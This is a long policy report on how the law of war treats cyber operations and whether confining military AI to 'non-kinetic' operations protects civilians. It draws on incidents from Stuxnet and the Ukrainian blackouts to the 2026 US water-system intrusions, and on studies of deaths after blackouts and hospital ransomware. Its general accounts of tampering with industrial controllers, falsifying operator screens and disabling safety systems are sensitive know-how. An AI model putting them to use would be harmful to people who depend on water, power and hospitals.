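Lawyers disagree about whether distinction applies below the threshold of an attack. Article 48 of the protocol requires forces to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, but the more detailed prohibitions refer to "attacks". CCDCOE's *Military objectives* takes the broader view that operations short of an attack must also target only military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic agree in their general account of the law, with exceptions for espionage and psychological operations, but in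 the scenario without fires they mention only constant care and some special protections. The U.S. Department of Defense takes the narrower view that operations below the threshold may target civilians or civilian objects if militarily necessary.

Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), three ICRC lawyers, argue in *Twenty Years On* that Article 48 and related provisions should prohibit operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet service, even if these are not attacks. Schmitt doubts that governments will accept this soon, because it would rule out too many operations they want to keep available.

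The duty in Article 57 is less controversial. It requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. A planner who wants to erase data would presumably have to consider who needs it and avoid pointless harm. But the article does not specify how much harm is too much, so a violation would be hard to prove.

The law of war gives some things special protection even from operations that are not attacks, including medical services, humanitarian relief and objects that civilians need to survive. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The Department of Defense applies this rule to cyber operations that fall short of an attack, and holds that they should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily. But Bobenrieth and Watts point out that U.S. guidance does not explain whether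 disrupting, rerouting or intercepting data counts as destruction or seizure.

Special protections can prohibit an operation altogether. If none applies and the operation does not count as an attack, no clear rule requires a commander to cancel it on the grounds that it would disrupt too many civilian lives for too little military gain.

### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

IHL applies only during armed conflict. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may use force against another state. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", which has a different meaning from "attack" in Article 49 of the protocol.

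The usual test compares an operation's "scale and effects" with those of conventional force. The phrase comes from a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, in which the International Court of Justice used it to distinguish armed attacks from minor border incidents. The Tallinn Manual also applies it to the use of force, a lower threshold. The Department of Defense gives three examples of cyber operations that would probably count as a use of force: causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. It says crippling an army's logistics systems might also count.

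The logistics example shows that an operation can meet one test but not the other. Corrupting an army's records of fuel and spare parts could be a use of force because it leaves the army unable to fight. In a war already under way, the same operation would not be an attack under the restrictive reading if it caused no physical harm. Conversely, disabling a single army server during a war could be an attack under France's interpretation, but in peacetime it would probably be too small to count as a use of force.

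A mistake about the use-of-force threshold could start a shooting war, because a state targeted by an AI confined to cyber operations could still respond with missiles. The United States holds that any illegal use of force may trigger the right of self-defence, while the International Court of Justice reserves that right for the gravest uses of force. The Department of Defense also acknowledges that a target could interpret an intelligence-gathering intrusion as a hostile act.

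### Testing the two readings

Israel's main argument for the restrictive reading is that it matches how states have always understood the law. In Israel's view, the concept of an attack has always included physical damage, which is why states never treated certain kinds of electronic warfare, psychological warfare or economic sanctions as attacks. The argument has force, because if disabling a system is enough, it isn't obvious why jamming a radio was never an attack. France's exception for propaganda websites looks like an attempt to deal with this problem.

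But the treaty's wording also offers some support for the view that an attack need not damage anything. Article 52 defines military objectives partly by the advantage that their "destruction, capture or neutralization" would bring, and the ICRC argues that "neutralization" would be an odd word to include if every attack had to cause damage. Neither textual argument is decisive, so the purpose of the rules matters a lot. Ireland warns that on a narrower reading, an operation to shut down a civilian electricity, banking or communications network might escape the essential rules that protect civilians. It is hard to believe that states wrote rules to protect civilians from bombs that cut off their electricity but would accept cyber operations doing the same without restriction.

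The restrictive reading might also allow forces to use less destructive means than bombs. Schmitt describes several, such as disrupting a command centre's communications instead of bombing it, or locking a drawbridge in the raised position so that enemy troops cannot cross. The bridge would remain intact, and the force could lower it again for civilians. The Department of Defense also sees reversible cyber operations as a way to reduce civilian harm.

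But the expansive reading doesn't forbid these operations. The command centre is a military objective, and a bridge that enemy troops must cross can be one too. Planners could disable them after weighing the harm to civilians, as they would have to before bombing them. Schmitt thinks the law already requires the cyber option if it would achieve the same effect with less risk to civilians and no loss of military advantage. The Department of Defense gives commanders more freedom by also letting them consider cost, effectiveness and the chance that the enemy will learn to block the tool.

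The restrictive reading mainly adds civilian targets. Schmitt gives the example of flooding enemy civilian media with traffic to weaken support for the war. Bombing the same broadcaster would be unlawful if it was a civilian object, so the cyber operation would not replace a lawful air strike. Supporters could argue that the operation might help end the war sooner. That is possible, but people have used the same argument to justify bombing cities.

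The restrictive reading has another weakness when effects are hard to predict. The precaution rule most clearly obliges planners to find out who else depends on a target, but under this reading it applies only if they can already expect physical harm. An officer who assumes that a hospital's backup generator works therefore has less legal reason to check whether it does. The test is what one could reasonably expect, so deliberate ignorance is no excuse, and the duty of constant care may require some checking. Still, it would be safer to investigate before deciding that the strict rules don't apply.

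The expansive reading is limited too, because proportionality counts only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to objects. The Department of Defense leaves out brief internet outages and lost online sales, for example. Schmitt considers undersea cables, which carry more than 95% of international data. Cutting one could disrupt a whole country, but little of that disruption would count as civilian harm under the current rule. Calling more operations "attacks" would therefore help civilians less than it seems to, unless states also counted lost services as damage.

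Military and civilian users often share the same networks, and on the prevailing view, any military use can turn a civilian object into a military objective. A grid that supplies a base and a hospital may therefore be a lawful target under either reading. The expansive reading only adds a duty to weigh the effect on the hospital.

On balance, the expansive reading protects civilians better, and it rules out fewer of the gentler options available to armed forces than its critics suggest. It is less clear whether it will prevail. In 2022 Schmitt predicted that governments would reject the restrictive reading as their own societies came to rely more on computers. Biller, writing for the Lieber Institute in January 2026, saw a strong incentive for governments to favor the restrictive reading, because they can design cyber operations to avoid physical effects and then declare that these are not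 attacks.

### What this means for a "non-kinetic" safeguard

A rule that lets AI conduct any operation that doesn't use kinetic means would permit some operations that even the restrictive reading treats as attacks. For example, an AI could cut power to an airfield to make an aircraft crash, or to a hospital where patients would foreseeably die as a result.

The rule would also allow every operation below the threshold for an attack, where the law imposes the fewest limits. An AI working for a government with a restrictive view of what counts as an attack could erase social security records without anyone weighing the loss. The government could truthfully say that the AI was confined to non-kinetic work, carried out no attacks and followed the law.

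A better-drafted safeguard might use the legal test and bar AI from carrying out attacks by any means. This would rule out the airfield and hospital operations, but the drafters would have to say which reading of "attack" they meant. The Senate bill's clause on using AI to plan attacks has the same problem.

Even with a clear definition, someone would have to predict before the code runs whether the operation will only switch off a machine or also start a fire. Biller expects AI-enabled operations to move too fast for lawyers to review each one. Lawyers would instead approve broad categories of capability in advance, before anyone knew which grid the code would enter or which hospitals that grid supplied.

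## How does computer code break things, and what has it done so far?

Predicting whether a cyber operation will only switch off a machine or also start a fire requires knowing how code acts on machinery. Unlike a bomb, which carries its own energy to the target, code relies on energy that is already there, such as the steam in a boiler, the spin of a turbine or the current in a power line. The worst it can do in one place therefore depends mostly on what that place contains. An intruder who controls a small town's well pump can leave people short of water, while one with the same control over a chemical plant might cause an explosion.

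### Four ways code causes physical harm

The most direct way for code to break a machine is to send it a harmful command. Engineers designed many industrial controllers for closed networks, so these devices carry out any command in the right format without checking who sent it. Such a command can make a motor spin too fast or keep a valve shut while pressure builds behind it.

An intruder can also hide the true readings. If the screens show normal temperatures and pressures, the operators have no reason to step in, and a fault they would usually catch in a minute can continue until something breaks.

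Dangerous plants also have a separate safety system that shuts everything down if a reading passes a set limit. Disabling it does no harm by itself, but the next serious fault, whether accidental or caused by the intruder, can then turn into a fire or a gas leak.

Finally, code can cause harm by cutting off a service that people depend on, even if nothing at the plant breaks. This indirect harm usually grows the longer the outage lasts. Most households can manage an hour without heating in January, but not a week.

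An intruder may be able to stop a machine just by sending the operators' own "off" command. Breaking it is generally much harder, because the intruder usually has to understand that particular plant and get past its safeguards, some of which, like a mechanical relief valve, have no computer to hack.

### Destroying machines

The clearest demonstration that code can destroy heavy machinery was the Aurora test of 4 March 2007, in which engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. government research centre, attacked their own 27-ton diesel generator. They tampered with a protective device that disconnects the generator from the grid when something goes wrong, making it repeatedly disconnect and reconnect the generator at the wrong moments. Each reconnection wrenched the machine. It shook, threw off parts, began to smoke and was beyond repair after about three minutes. A real attack could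 have been quicker, because the engineers kept pausing to inspect the damage.

The test didn't settle how hard this would be in practice, because the engineers chose the target, knew how it worked and had nobody trying to stop them.

Around 2009, a program called Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop. Its makers could not steer it once it was inside, so they had to build every decision into the code. Stuxnet was therefore an early autonomous cyber capability, meaning software that carries out an operation without real-time human control, although it followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

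Stuxnet changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that separate uranium, until some failed, while playing back normal readings to the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges the previous winter, and thought Stuxnet was a likely cause. The estimate is uncertain because this model of centrifuge often broke down anyway. Iran replaced the machines within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

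The designers took great care to limit the damage. The sabotage code ran only if it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to a large set of motor drives from either of two manufacturers, running at speeds typical of centrifuges. An infected memory stick could pass the program to at most three computers, and the program stopped spreading in June 2012. Some lawyers think the program would probably have satisfied the rules on distinction and proportionality if its makers had used it in a war.

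Stuxnet's limits on damage worked better than its limits on spread. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron later disclosed that it had found Stuxnet on its network. Nobody has reported physical damage outside Natanz, but many companies had to search for the program and remove it, and anyone who obtained a copy could study how it worked. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that its escape surprised officials, but neither government has confirmed this.

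Stuxnet is the best evidence that a military can confine a cyber weapon's physical damage to one target. But its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same design, and few planners will have a copy of the plant they want to attack.

Two steelworks also seem to have suffered physical damage, though the evidence is weaker. In December 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that intruders had entered a German steel mill's office network and, through it, the production systems. Controls failed and the staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, causing "massive" damage. The agency did not name the mill, the date or the culprits, and no one else has published evidence. It isn't clear that the intruders meant to harm the furnace. They may have tampered with computers they didn't understand, in which case an attempt at theft or spying damaged heavy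 equipment by accident.

On 27 June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked three Iranian steel companies. It released what looked like security-camera footage from one of them, the Khuzestan Steel Company. In the footage, workers walk away shortly before a machine spills molten steel and starts a fire. The group said it had taken care to protect innocent people. The company's chief executive said the attack had failed and not harmed production. Israeli media hinted that Israel was responsible, but no government has confirmed it. If the footage is genuine, the attackers may well have waited for the floor to clear, but a worker who turned back could still have been killed.

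### Cutting off power and heat

Ukraine has had the best-documented attacks on a civilian service. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control computers at three regional power companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, some for up to six hours. The intruders worked largely through the companies' own control software, the kind of built-in function that the Pentagon's 2026 instruction on testing cyber weapons leaves out. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

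The effects on the companies lasted longer than the blackout. The intruders had also erased computers and corrupted the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, leaving some devices beyond repair. More than two months later, the control rooms were still not fully working. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts would count a loss of functionality as damage if the repair requires replacing physical parts, so by that test this operation arguably caused damage as well as an outage.

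A shorter blackout followed just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when a program later named Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour. In 2019 the industrial security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had intended to do much more damage. They had also tried to disable devices that protect the equipment from dangerous currents, but failed because of a mistake in the code. If they had succeeded, engineers hurrying to restore power might have destroyed equipment by switching it back on without protection, and repairs could have taken weeks or months.

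In 2020, U.S. prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, with crimes that included both blackouts. The attribution is among the firmest in this field, although an indictment does not prove guilt and Russia denies involvement.

An attack on heating in the western city of Lviv lasted longer than either blackout. On 22 January 2024, intruders made controllers at the municipal heating company give false measurements. The system then pumped cold water to more than 600 apartment buildings, and residents went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which published the case that July, did not name a culprit. The attackers used internet addresses in Moscow, which fits Russian involvement but doesn't prove it. No one has reported deaths. A longer outage could have killed frail residents, and water freezing in the pipes could have made the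 buildings hard to heat again.

Poland came close to a similar but larger outage. On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer emergencies, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers ruined some controllers at the wind and solar farms, and grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the computers.

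CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the wind and solar farms had shut down. The attack on the heating plant is more concerning, though erasing its computers might not have stopped the heat, since staff can run some equipment by hand. Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found links to hackers whom the United States associates with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security company ESET suspected the GRU hackers accused of causing the Ukrainian blackouts.

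### Disabling a safety system

In 2017, hackers reached the safety system computers of a Saudi petrochemical complex, which journalists later identified as Petro Rabigh. They installed a program now called Triton, which could have let them change or disable the safety functions. In June, part of the complex shut down unexpectedly, and staff attributed it to a malfunction. After another shutdown in August, investigators found the hackers' code.

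The shutdowns were lucky. A flaw in the attackers' work had made the safety controllers detect an error and shut the plant down safely. Without that flaw, the intruders might have stayed undetected until they were ready to cause a dangerous fault elsewhere in the plant. An explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas could then have killed workers and people living nearby.

The evidence about who did it is fairly strong. In 2022 U.S. prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a research institute under Russia's defence ministry. They alleged that the program would have let the attackers damage the plant and injure people while the controls appeared to work normally. Investigators don't know whether the attackers had decided to cause an explosion or only wanted the option.

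### The attacks on American water systems in 2026

In late July 2026, during the U.S. war with Iran, intruders tampered with control equipment at water utilities across the United States. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, could not recall another time when hacks had affected operations at so many targets at once (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

Minnesota reported by far the most cases. Attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems there on 26 and 27 July. Stengle and Tucker (2026) point out in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that this number exaggerates the disruption, because the state counted every system with confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water. The state kept most of the systems' names secret. WNOV (2026) lists the four that became public as Braham, Maple Plain, Plymouth and South St. Paul.

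Three of the four cities kept their water running. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack cut communications with two water towers and several stations that pump sewage uphill. Some automatic controls failed in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed up its response. Staff in all three cities switched to manual procedures.

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, was hit harder. On Monday 27 July, an operator noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well wasn't supplying it. The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant, according to a city statement in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). "There was power — but there was no controls," Mayor Nate George told MPR News. The city asked residents to save water while they relied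 on what was left in the tower.

Crews took manual control of the pump and got the plant running again. This took around 90 minutes, according to the mayor in *America’s Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026), or nearly two hours, according to the trade magazine Municipal Sewer & Water (2026). The attack did not damage the plant or the water. Braham has since taken the plant off the internet.

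Braham suffered little harm because it had water in the tower and people who knew how to run the pump by hand. The attackers had no control over either. If the tower had been almost empty, or if the only operator had been away, the same intrusion could have left homes without water and fire crews short of it.

Utilities in other states had similar problems. Michigan counted nine affected systems, but a state official quoted in Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) said all of them continued to operate safely. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials briefly advised residents to boil their water. New Jersey had outages too. By early August, the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to sources cited in CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. SecureWorld's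 *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) also lists South Dakota and Alabama.

### What the FBI found

On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a public alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), about intrusions reported by utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. Some involved degraded water operations. The intruders targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. They reached the controllers over the open internet and changed settings and passwords, which left utilities unable to monitor their equipment and, in some cases, unable to control it. At least one organisation also found changes to the controllers' programs at several sites.

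The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes and make people ill, even if no one has tampered with the treatment process. On the same day, the federal cyber defence agency, CISA (2026), confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It warned that tampering with exposed equipment could cause physical damage in severe cases.

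According to the alert, the harm in each place depended on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, what the equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An attacker who sent the same commands to 30 towns might not have known which of them would flood.

In an advisory included in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, CISA later said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. SecureWorld's headline gives the count as 100 utilities, but one utility can have several exposed systems. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. SecureWorld takes this to mean that they were mostly attempts to explore and gain access, which is hard to reconcile with the flooding and lost pressure in the FBI alert. CISA probably meant significant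 for the national water supply, since flooding in one town can be serious for its residents.

### Was it Iran?

The FBI did not name a culprit in its alert. U.S. intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, several officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. As of mid-August, neither Iran's government nor its best-known hacker groups had claimed responsibility.

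President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible. Noyes notes that even officials who suspected Iran called their findings preliminary and thought someone might be impersonating Iran to raise tensions. Minnesota had not established that one culprit was behind all its cases. Iran is the most likely suspect, given the war and its past attacks on water systems, but the public evidence is much weaker than it is for the Ukrainian blackouts.

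Uncertainty about who carried out an attack is itself dangerous, because officials could blame a country they are already fighting and escalate the war over something it didn't do.

The evidence is firmer for an earlier campaign. FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), last updated four days before the Minnesota attacks, blames a group affiliated with Iran for disrupting controllers in the water, energy and local government sectors since at least March. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The agencies had previously linked a similar campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard. That campaign compromised at least 75 devices from November 2023 onwards. One victim was the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose equipment displayed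 anti-Israel messages.

The 2026 campaign went well beyond messages. The intruders falsified data on operators' screens and disabled critical alarms and shutdown functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site, they left the controller's normal program running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. These methods resemble those used at Natanz and in Saudi Arabia, but the targets were American public services. The agencies don't describe any injuries or destroyed equipment.

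The July attacks looked cruder. The intruders mostly locked operators out, and the operators noticed quickly. An attack that people notice at once is easier to contain than one that leaves the screens looking normal, which is another reason Braham's short outage is a poor guide to how bad such intrusions can get.

The attackers may be moving towards the more dangerous method. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against the water and energy sectors in the United States and Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety.

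### How far could an attack on water spread?

Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that an attack on a transmission grid could affect several states, whereas a disruption to a water system stays within one community because water systems generally don't connect to each other. About 81% of the water systems that supply homes year-round serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together these small systems serve only 7% of the customers.

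But some water systems serve millions of people. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which together supply about 26.6 million people. Contaminated water in one large city would be a disaster even if no other city were affected.

Having separate pipes also doesn't protect utilities much if they use the same equipment. In its alert, the FBI warns that outside contractors often set up several customers' networks similarly, so an intruder who gets into one may be able to get into the others the same way. Attackers may also be getting faster at finding targets. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes a federal warning about AI-assisted scripts that identify vulnerable controllers.

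Noyes proposes requiring every water system above a modest size to prove each year that it can run by hand for 72 hours. That would limit the harm from most of the July intrusions, whoever or whatever was behind them. It would help less against an attack that contaminates water or breaks a pump before anyone notices.

### Rare damage and near misses

| Incident | Physical damage | Loss of service | Who was responsible? |
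|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | Generator destroyed | None | U.S. engineers, openly |
| Natanz, around 2009 | About 1,000 centrifuges, by one estimate | Months to replace them | United States and Israel, according to press reports |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Blast furnace, on one agency's word | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Some control devices | Up to six hours | GRU officers, according to a U.S. indictment |
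| Ukraine, 2016 | None reported | About an hour | GRU officers, according to a U.S. indictment |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | None reported | Two emergency shutdowns | Employee of a Russian state institute, according to a U.S. indictment |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Fire, on the attackers' evidence | Disputed | Predatory Sparrow; Israel suspected |
| Lviv, 2024 | None reported | Almost two days | Not established; Russia suspected |
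| Poland, 2025 | Some controllers | No loss of power or heat | Russia suspected |
| U.S. water systems, July 2026 | Flooding reported | 90 minutes to two hours at Braham | Not established; Iran suspected |

Code can destroy machinery, but it has rarely done so. Natanz is the only well-documented case of large-scale destruction outside a laboratory, and that attack probably took two governments years of work. Public services came back within two days in every case where the duration is known, and there is no public report of a death from any of these incidents. This is good evidence in favour of confining AI to non-kinetic operations, as far as typical severity is concerned.

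This record is weaker evidence about the worst case, because several of these incidents were near misses, and their outcomes were not mild because the attackers used code instead of explosives. In Kyiv in 2016 and in Saudi Arabia, the attackers' own mistakes prevented possible destruction. At the Polish heating plant, security software stopped the attack. At the unnamed American site, where intruders overrode the safe operating limits, one more fault would apparently have been enough to cause damage.

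The mistakes may not have been just luck. Industrial plants are complicated and differ from one another, so an attacker who has never run the plant is likely to get something wrong, which may explain why so few attacks have destroyed anything. But errors also make the results less predictable. The damage to the German furnace may have been an accident, and an error in a program meant only to pause a process could cause damage that nobody intended.

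The public list is also incomplete. Companies and governments often keep such incidents secret, and the Saudi staff at first mistook sabotage for an ordinary fault. Most of the known attacks took place outside full-scale war between major powers, when attackers had reasons to hold back. U.S. officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has hidden inside American infrastructure, potentially to disrupt it during a conflict over Taiwan. If that is its purpose, the lack of disruption so far is weak evidence of what it could do once a war began.

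## How does the harm of cyber operations compare with that of bombing?

Russia has launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid since 2015 and has also struck it with missiles and drones since October 2022. These attacks offer some evidence of what cyber operations can do in a major war, and they are the best natural comparison between cyber operations and bombing because the attacker and the target are the same.

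### One grid under both kinds of attack

The missiles and drones have done far more harm. In the winter of 2025–2026, Russian strikes often cut off power to millions of people at once, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Damage to power plants left Ukraine so short of electricity that the authorities rationed it, and at times people had power for only a couple of hours a day. Strikes on heating plants left many people without heat or hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C. The outages also stopped the water supply in tall buildings, disrupted healthcare and drove some people from their homes.

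Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating facilities between October 2025 and March 2026, and much of the damage will last. The office's press release, *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026), says Ukraine cannot fully restore its generating capacity by the next winter. The Star's *Ukraine will face summer power shortages after Russian attacks, think tank says* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged more than half of that capacity and that blackouts in Kyiv lasted as long as 14 to 16 hours.

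The strikes also kill people directly. Between 10 October and late November 2022, attacks on the energy system killed 77 civilians and injured 272, according to UN figures in the Kyiv Independent. Global Issues (2024) reported that four more waves of attacks in spring 2024 killed six people and injured at least 45.

Cyber attacks on Ukraine's power grid look mild compared with the missile campaign that began on 10 October 2022. The blackouts that hackers caused in 2015 and 2016 ended within hours. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack, which cut power on the day the missile campaign began. Sandworm, the GRU hacking group that U.S. prosecutors blame for the two earlier blackouts, had broken into the victim's network by June and may have needed only two months to prepare the part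 of the attack that cut the power. The Record (2023) called the outage "temporary". Mandiant, the security company that investigated it, did not name the victim or say how many customers lost power.

| Attack on Ukraine's grid | Who lost power | How long | Repair | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Power back the same day; control rooms impaired for over two months | None reported |
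| Cyber, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply | About an hour | No lasting damage reported | None reported |
| Cyber, October 2022 | Not disclosed | "Temporary" | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Missiles and drones, October–November 2022 | Millions of people | Weeks of rolling cuts | Months | 77 killed in the strikes |
| Missiles and drones, winter 2025–2026 | Often millions of people at once | Months of rolling cuts | Impossible to finish by the next winter | Part of 1,272 civilians killed in all hostilities from December to May |

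The two campaigns differed greatly in size, since Russia often launched hundreds of missiles and drones at once, while a cyber attack needs only a small team. But Russia had some of the world's most experienced grid hackers and still relied on missiles to keep the power off, which suggests that its hackers could not have done so.

There are other possible explanations. A cyber attack is useful partly because the attacker can deny it, and deniability mattered less once Russia was openly at war. Ukraine had also spent years learning to defend its grid. In April 2022 its defenders stopped a Sandworm attack that, according to a Ukrainian energy official, could have cut power to two million people. A country with less practice might have lost power on that scale.

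The clearest advantage of cyber operations over bombing is that their effects are easier to reverse. A missile can destroy a large transformer, which may take more than a year to replace. A cyberattack that cuts power by opening a breaker leaves the breaker undamaged, and a crew can close it by hand. But this advantage depends on what the attacker tries to do. The part of the 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid that failed could have caused damage lasting months.

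### Deaths that nobody connects to the attack

A cyberattack that causes a blackout can kill people even when no deaths are reported. A missile leaves bodies in the rubble, but people killed by a blackout die in their homes and in hospital beds, often a day or two later and from causes that look natural. Researchers can usually find these deaths only by comparing the total number of deaths with an estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

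The best-known study of this kind is Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out*, on the blackout that hit New York City on 14 and 15 August 2003. They modelled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, and tested whether deaths were unusually high during the blackout. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from other causes by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. The death rate stayed slightly high for the rest of the month instead of dipping, so the extra deaths weren't just those of very ill people who would have died a few days later.

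The accidental 2003 blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A software fault contributed by silencing the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't notice that their lines were failing. An intruder who silenced alarms at a bad moment might be able to start a similar chain of failures, although nobody has yet done so.

The evidence from a more recent accident is less certain. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares recorded deaths with predictions from a model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024. It estimates that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the excess. The official death count for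 Spain was seven. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar estimate of 147, but its range included zero.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. Some of the people who died may therefore have had only days to live. The mild spring weather probably also kept deaths down. Power cuts are more dangerous in extreme heat or cold and for frail people. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, mortality within a week was about 25% higher in nursing homes that lost power, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

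These studies make the lack of recorded deaths from cyber attacks on power grids less reassuring. If the 225,000 customers who lost power in Ukraine in 2015 represented half a million people, a blackout lasting about a day would have caused about six extra deaths among them at New York's rate. The real outage was much shorter, so the number was probably lower, but nobody would have noticed even six extra deaths, because about 20 people die on an ordinary day in a Ukrainian population of that size.

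The 90 extra deaths during New York's blackout exceed the 77 direct deaths in the first weeks of Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy system. If a cyberattack caused a longer blackout in a large city, it could do as much harm as some bombing.

Counting indirect harm raises the toll of cyber operations above zero, but it also raises the toll of bombing. If ten hours without power in mild weather killed people in Spain, weeks without heating at −20°C probably killed many more in Ukraine. The UN's casualty figures leave out those deaths because they cover only people whom the hostilities killed or injured directly. As long as bombing causes longer outages than cyber operations, it will usually be deadlier.

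### Attacks on hospitals

Ransomware provides better evidence about deaths caused by code itself, because criminals have used it against many hospitals. When an attack disables a hospital's computers, doctors may be unable to look up a patient's X-rays or allergies, and nurses cannot monitor patients remotely.

In the working paper version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, since neither the patients nor the hospital could have planned around it. They compared these patients with others discharged shortly before the attack, then compared that difference with the equivalent difference at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been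 attacked.

The risk of dying in hospital rose by 21% in this comparison, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The increase was 36% when the researchers used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the control group. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, which delayed care or forced ambulances to go elsewhere, it was between 36% and 55%. The final version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), puts the overall increase at 34–38%, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. Deaths in hospital rise from about three in 100 of these patients normally to about four in 100 during an attack (SecureWorld, 2024).

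The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have been so ill that the attack shortened their lives by only a few weeks, or the effect may have been too small to detect over a longer period.

The researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in all. That is one death for every two to four hospitals, not counting patients with other insurance. A bomb on a working hospital would usually kill far more people. But these attackers wanted money and so had some reason to let hospitals recover, which a military that wanted to cause harm would not have.

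Individual deaths are very rarely linked to cyber attacks. On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* (2025). The magazine also reports 170 cases of harm to patients, two of them severe.

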